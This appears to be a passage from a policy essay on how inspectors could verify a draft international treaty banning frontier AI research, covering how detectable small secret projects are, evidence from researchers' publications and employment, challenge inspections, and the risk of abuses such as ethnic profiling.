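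### How visible a secret project would be

According to the draft treaty, intelligence agencies would probably notice large secret efforts but would be less likely to notice small ones, since a few researchers with ordinary hardware could work on a different approach to machine intelligence. Scher, writing alone a year later, judges AI research harder to detect than past secret weapons programs, because only its data centers and chips take up much physical space, and it needs relatively few chips.

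These views are compatible if small projects can't accomplish much, but the draft treaty's rules give some reason to think they can. The treaty would let people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. About half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 required less than half that much hardware. A small group could therefore do a good deal of forbidden research on chips it was allowed to own, and even a perfect search for hidden data centers would not detect that work.

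The main counterargument is that many ideas work in small experiments and then fail in large ones. Scher also cites research showing that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on the scale of training. Researchers on a secret project would not know which of their ideas worked at scale unless they ran a large experiment, which is easier to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that searchers can usually find a facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody has tried to conceal it. A facility with 100 is harder to find because it fits inside a 12-meter container and has no distinctive cooling equipment outside. They do not rule out that a state actively hiding its facilities could conceal one with as many as 100,000.

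Evidence about people would be most valuable for detecting the projects that satellites miss. But Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smaller facilities also employ fewer people and leave fewer traces. Watching researchers helps detect a small project only when the project needs someone with rare skills.

One such group may be researchers who specialize in breaking the security of computer hardware. A state that wanted to defeat monitoring devices built into AI chips would probably need some of them. An academic interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 of them, including graduate students. The academic thought that perhaps a handful of groups did very good work on attacks, and that they all knew each other. Inspectors could plausibly contact most of these people in advance. The specialty's small size makes it more like nuclear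 physics in 1940 than like AI as a whole.

That paper gives a fairly hopeful assessment of personnel evidence in general, but the violations it considers use thousands of chips for months and would normally involve hundreds of people. Even for these, it describes the effectiveness of whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence work as unclear. A project with 50 researchers and 1,000 chips would be harder to detect, and the disagreement about whether it would be found rests on judgment. Governments could get better evidence by hiding a small laboratory of their own and seeing whether their analysts found it.

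### When a ban silences everyone

The draft treaty would ban publishing and teaching forbidden research as well as doing it. Law-abiding researchers would then stop publishing on frontier AI at the same time as anyone who had joined a secret project.

The ban would make a researcher's silence less informative because ordinary researchers would also stop publishing on the subject. Flerov would have learned nothing from the missing fission papers if a treaty had banned fission research. If 97 percent of ordinary researchers and 99 percent of secret recruits published nothing on the subject in a year, silence would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.02.

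Observers would later regain some of the lost information. The draft treaty permits research on specific applications, such as drug discovery and medical diagnosis, and many former frontier researchers would presumably move into these fields and publish there. After a few years, observers would have a new baseline for who normally publishes, and a researcher who stopped publishing on drug discovery would stand out again.

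Inspectors might know more than they do now. Scher's catalog includes a review of sensitive but permitted research before publication. The reviewers would know that a researcher had submitted a paper even if it took a year to appear, much as Breit's committee knew about the fission papers it was holding back in 1940. Journalists and countries outside the agreement would see only a gap in the researcher's publications.

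Observers would have to look for activity that should have stopped. A new paper on a forbidden training method is strong evidence that someone broke the rules, but weak evidence of a secret state program, which would be unlikely to publish its results. The researcher may be defying the ban or may have misjudged its limits, since a better way to train a medical model could also improve general-purpose ones.

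Continued meetings are more ambiguous. Ten people who once trained models together and still meet every week may just be friends. If all ten also work for the same small freight company, a secret project becomes more plausible. But former colleagues often start companies together, and a freight company might well want to automate its scheduling. Inspectors could ask to see its customers and its software.

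Unexplained employment may be the most useful sign, because someone would be tracking employment under Article IX. How much it reveals depends on how many people are breaking the ban. Scher informally estimates that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. He calls the figure speculative and thinks it would depend on whether people believed the ban would be enforced.

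Effort includes money and chips as well as people, but as a rough illustration, suppose that 1 to 10 percent of 5,000 former frontier researchers keep doing this work illegally. Suppose also that inspectors can't confirm a job for 60 percent of these violators and 5 percent of the other researchers.

| Share who carry on | Violators without a confirmed job | Others without a confirmed job | Chance that such a person is a violator |
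|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent (50 people) | 30 | 248 | 11 percent |
| 10 percent (500 people) | 300 | 225 | 57 percent |

The sign has a likelihood ratio of 12 in both rows, but when nearly everyone obeys the ban, each suspect is more likely to be innocent. The violators in the table also need not belong to one state program, and many could be academics working alone.

### From an alarm to an inspection

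If only 1 percent of researchers continue banned work, inspectors would start with 278 people whose jobs they could not confirm, and about nine in ten would be innocent. Raiding all their homes would be unreasonable, but asking about these people would take little effort.

Under Article XI of the draft treaty, a government that receives a question has to acknowledge it within 36 hours and clarify the matter within five days. The procedure is modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for clarification. Five days may be enough to explain one building but not to trace hundreds of people who have changed careers, so a late answer about personnel would be weak evidence of guilt.

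Suppose the government's explanations clear 90 percent of the innocent people and, because some explanations are false, 30 percent of the violators. Inspectors then interview the rest, and the interviews clear 90 percent of the remaining innocent people and half of the remaining violators.

| Stage | Innocent people still under suspicion | Violators still under suspicion | Share who are violators |
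|---|---|---|---|
| No confirmed job | 248 | 30 | 11 percent |
| After the government explains | 25 | 21 | 46 percent |
| After interviews | 2 or 3 | 10 or 11 | 81 percent |

Two inexpensive steps turn a very weak sign into a fairly strong one. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because the steps are not independent. Someone whose lawful work is hard to document, for instance at a secretive trading firm, may also be hard to clear in an interview. The process also misses about 40 of the 50 violators, who had ordinary jobs or good cover stories, or lied well. But if the remaining ten work with the others, one confession could expose them all.

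*Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends a focused investigation when explanations leave doubts. Inspectors would interview more people from the same organization and spend more satellite and analyst time on it. The nuisance of being investigated gives a country a reason to keep its records in order.

An inspection of a suspected site would come next. Under the draft treaty, the host country must let inspectors in within 24 hours of the decision to inspect. During that time, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year, so inspectors couldn't use one on every group of former colleagues.

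The decision to inspect requires consensus in the agreement's Executive Council. This is a serious weakness because the Council's initial members would be the United States and China, and either could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. The other could then only draw its own conclusions. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives countries no right to refuse a challenge inspection, but Scher notes that nobody has ever requested one. He suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches instead.

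Inspectors looking for forbidden research might also find little evidence, because a team can wipe its laptops in an hour, while a suspicious reactor is hard to remove in a day. Scher is more hopeful, because researchers benefit from writing down their ideas and experiments and so often leave a paper trail. If a laboratory of 30 people had no notes at all, that would be suspicious too.

In an emergency, inspectors could demand that a country switch off some or all of its declared AI data centers during an investigation. This would be very expensive and would not stop a project that used hidden chips. The draft treaty allows sabotage and military strikes as a last resort if there is "credible evidence" of an attempt to build superintelligence. Missing researchers should not count as such evidence. Even after the interviews in the example, about one suspect in five is innocent, and nobody has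 established what the others are working on or for whom.

### The costs for researchers

A government that keeps a list of its AI researchers, knows where they work and can punish them for studying the wrong subject could easily misuse that power. It might call a critic's research forbidden, or question her friends and say the treaty requires it. Scher warns that governments could use some of his mechanisms for political repression, excessive surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research. Several of the mechanisms are intrusive even when used as intended. Researchers at high-risk organizations might have to accept monitoring software on their work devices and work in secured rooms without their phones.

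The commentary on the draft treaty acknowledges that governments could abuse the tracking of researchers, but argues that having no agreement would be worse, because perhaps one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. That is a reason to want some agreement, but it doesn't show that the agreement has to track individuals. An agreement could monitor only chips, though small groups could then do forbidden research on their 16 permitted chips with little risk of being caught.

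The proposals also differ on lie detectors. Scher would fund research to improve them and use them on high-risk researchers and officials. He concedes that scientists have not found polygraphs reliable for screening but thinks even a weak signal could prompt a closer look. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends against developing better lie detectors because governments could abuse them. Screening everyone with a weak test would also produce mostly false alarms. If a test caught 80 percent of 50 violators and wrongly flagged 10 percent of 4,950 innocent people, it would flag 535 people, of whom 40 were violators.

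Suspicion may also fall on people because of where they or their parents were born. The US Justice Department ran the China Initiative from November 2018 to February 2022 to counter economic espionage and trade secret theft. It also prosecuted university researchers, many for failing to disclose ties to Chinese institutions rather than spying. Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, lost his job before a judge acquitted him in September 2021. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2022, a year after his arrest. MIT Technology Review counted 148 people charged under the initiative by late 2021 and found that nearly 90 percent were of Chinese heritage. Matthew Olsen, the official who ended the program, defended the motives behind its cases but acknowledged that it had contributed to a harmful perception of bias.

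The initiative was one country's criminal enforcement, not conducted under a treaty, so it is only indirect evidence of how international inspectors would behave. But the American agency that Article IX requires would probably rely on some of the same investigators, and they would be looking for people who might help a Chinese project. Heritage would be nearly useless for identifying those people. Suppose 2,000 of 5,000 researchers have Chinese heritage and ten of the 5,000 are secretly working for China. Even if all ten were among the 2,000, the chance that a given researcher with Chinese heritage was one of them would be 0.5 percent.

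Such suspicion can also produce the signs observers look for. A frightened professor may drop a Chinese co-author, stop applying for federal grants or leave the country. An analyst who sees only her publication record and change of employer could take any of these as evidence that a state has recruited her.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes safeguards for interviews. Interviewers could ask only a narrow set of questions agreed in advance, and employees could tell their own government if pressed for trade secrets. The draft treaty would protect whistleblowers by voiding confidentiality contracts that forbid whistleblowing, offering asylum to them and their families, and treating retaliation against them as a violation. It also suggests limiting the powers of national agencies and making their work more transparent.

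These measures would not stop an agency from questioning Chinese-born researchers more often than their colleagues. An agreement could require agencies to choose whom to question based on past work, record the reason for each choice, and let outsiders check whether the innocent people questioned come disproportionately from one group. It could also fund permitted research, as the center for Soviet scientists did. Researchers with good, documented jobs have less reason to join a secret project, and inspectors have less reason to question them.
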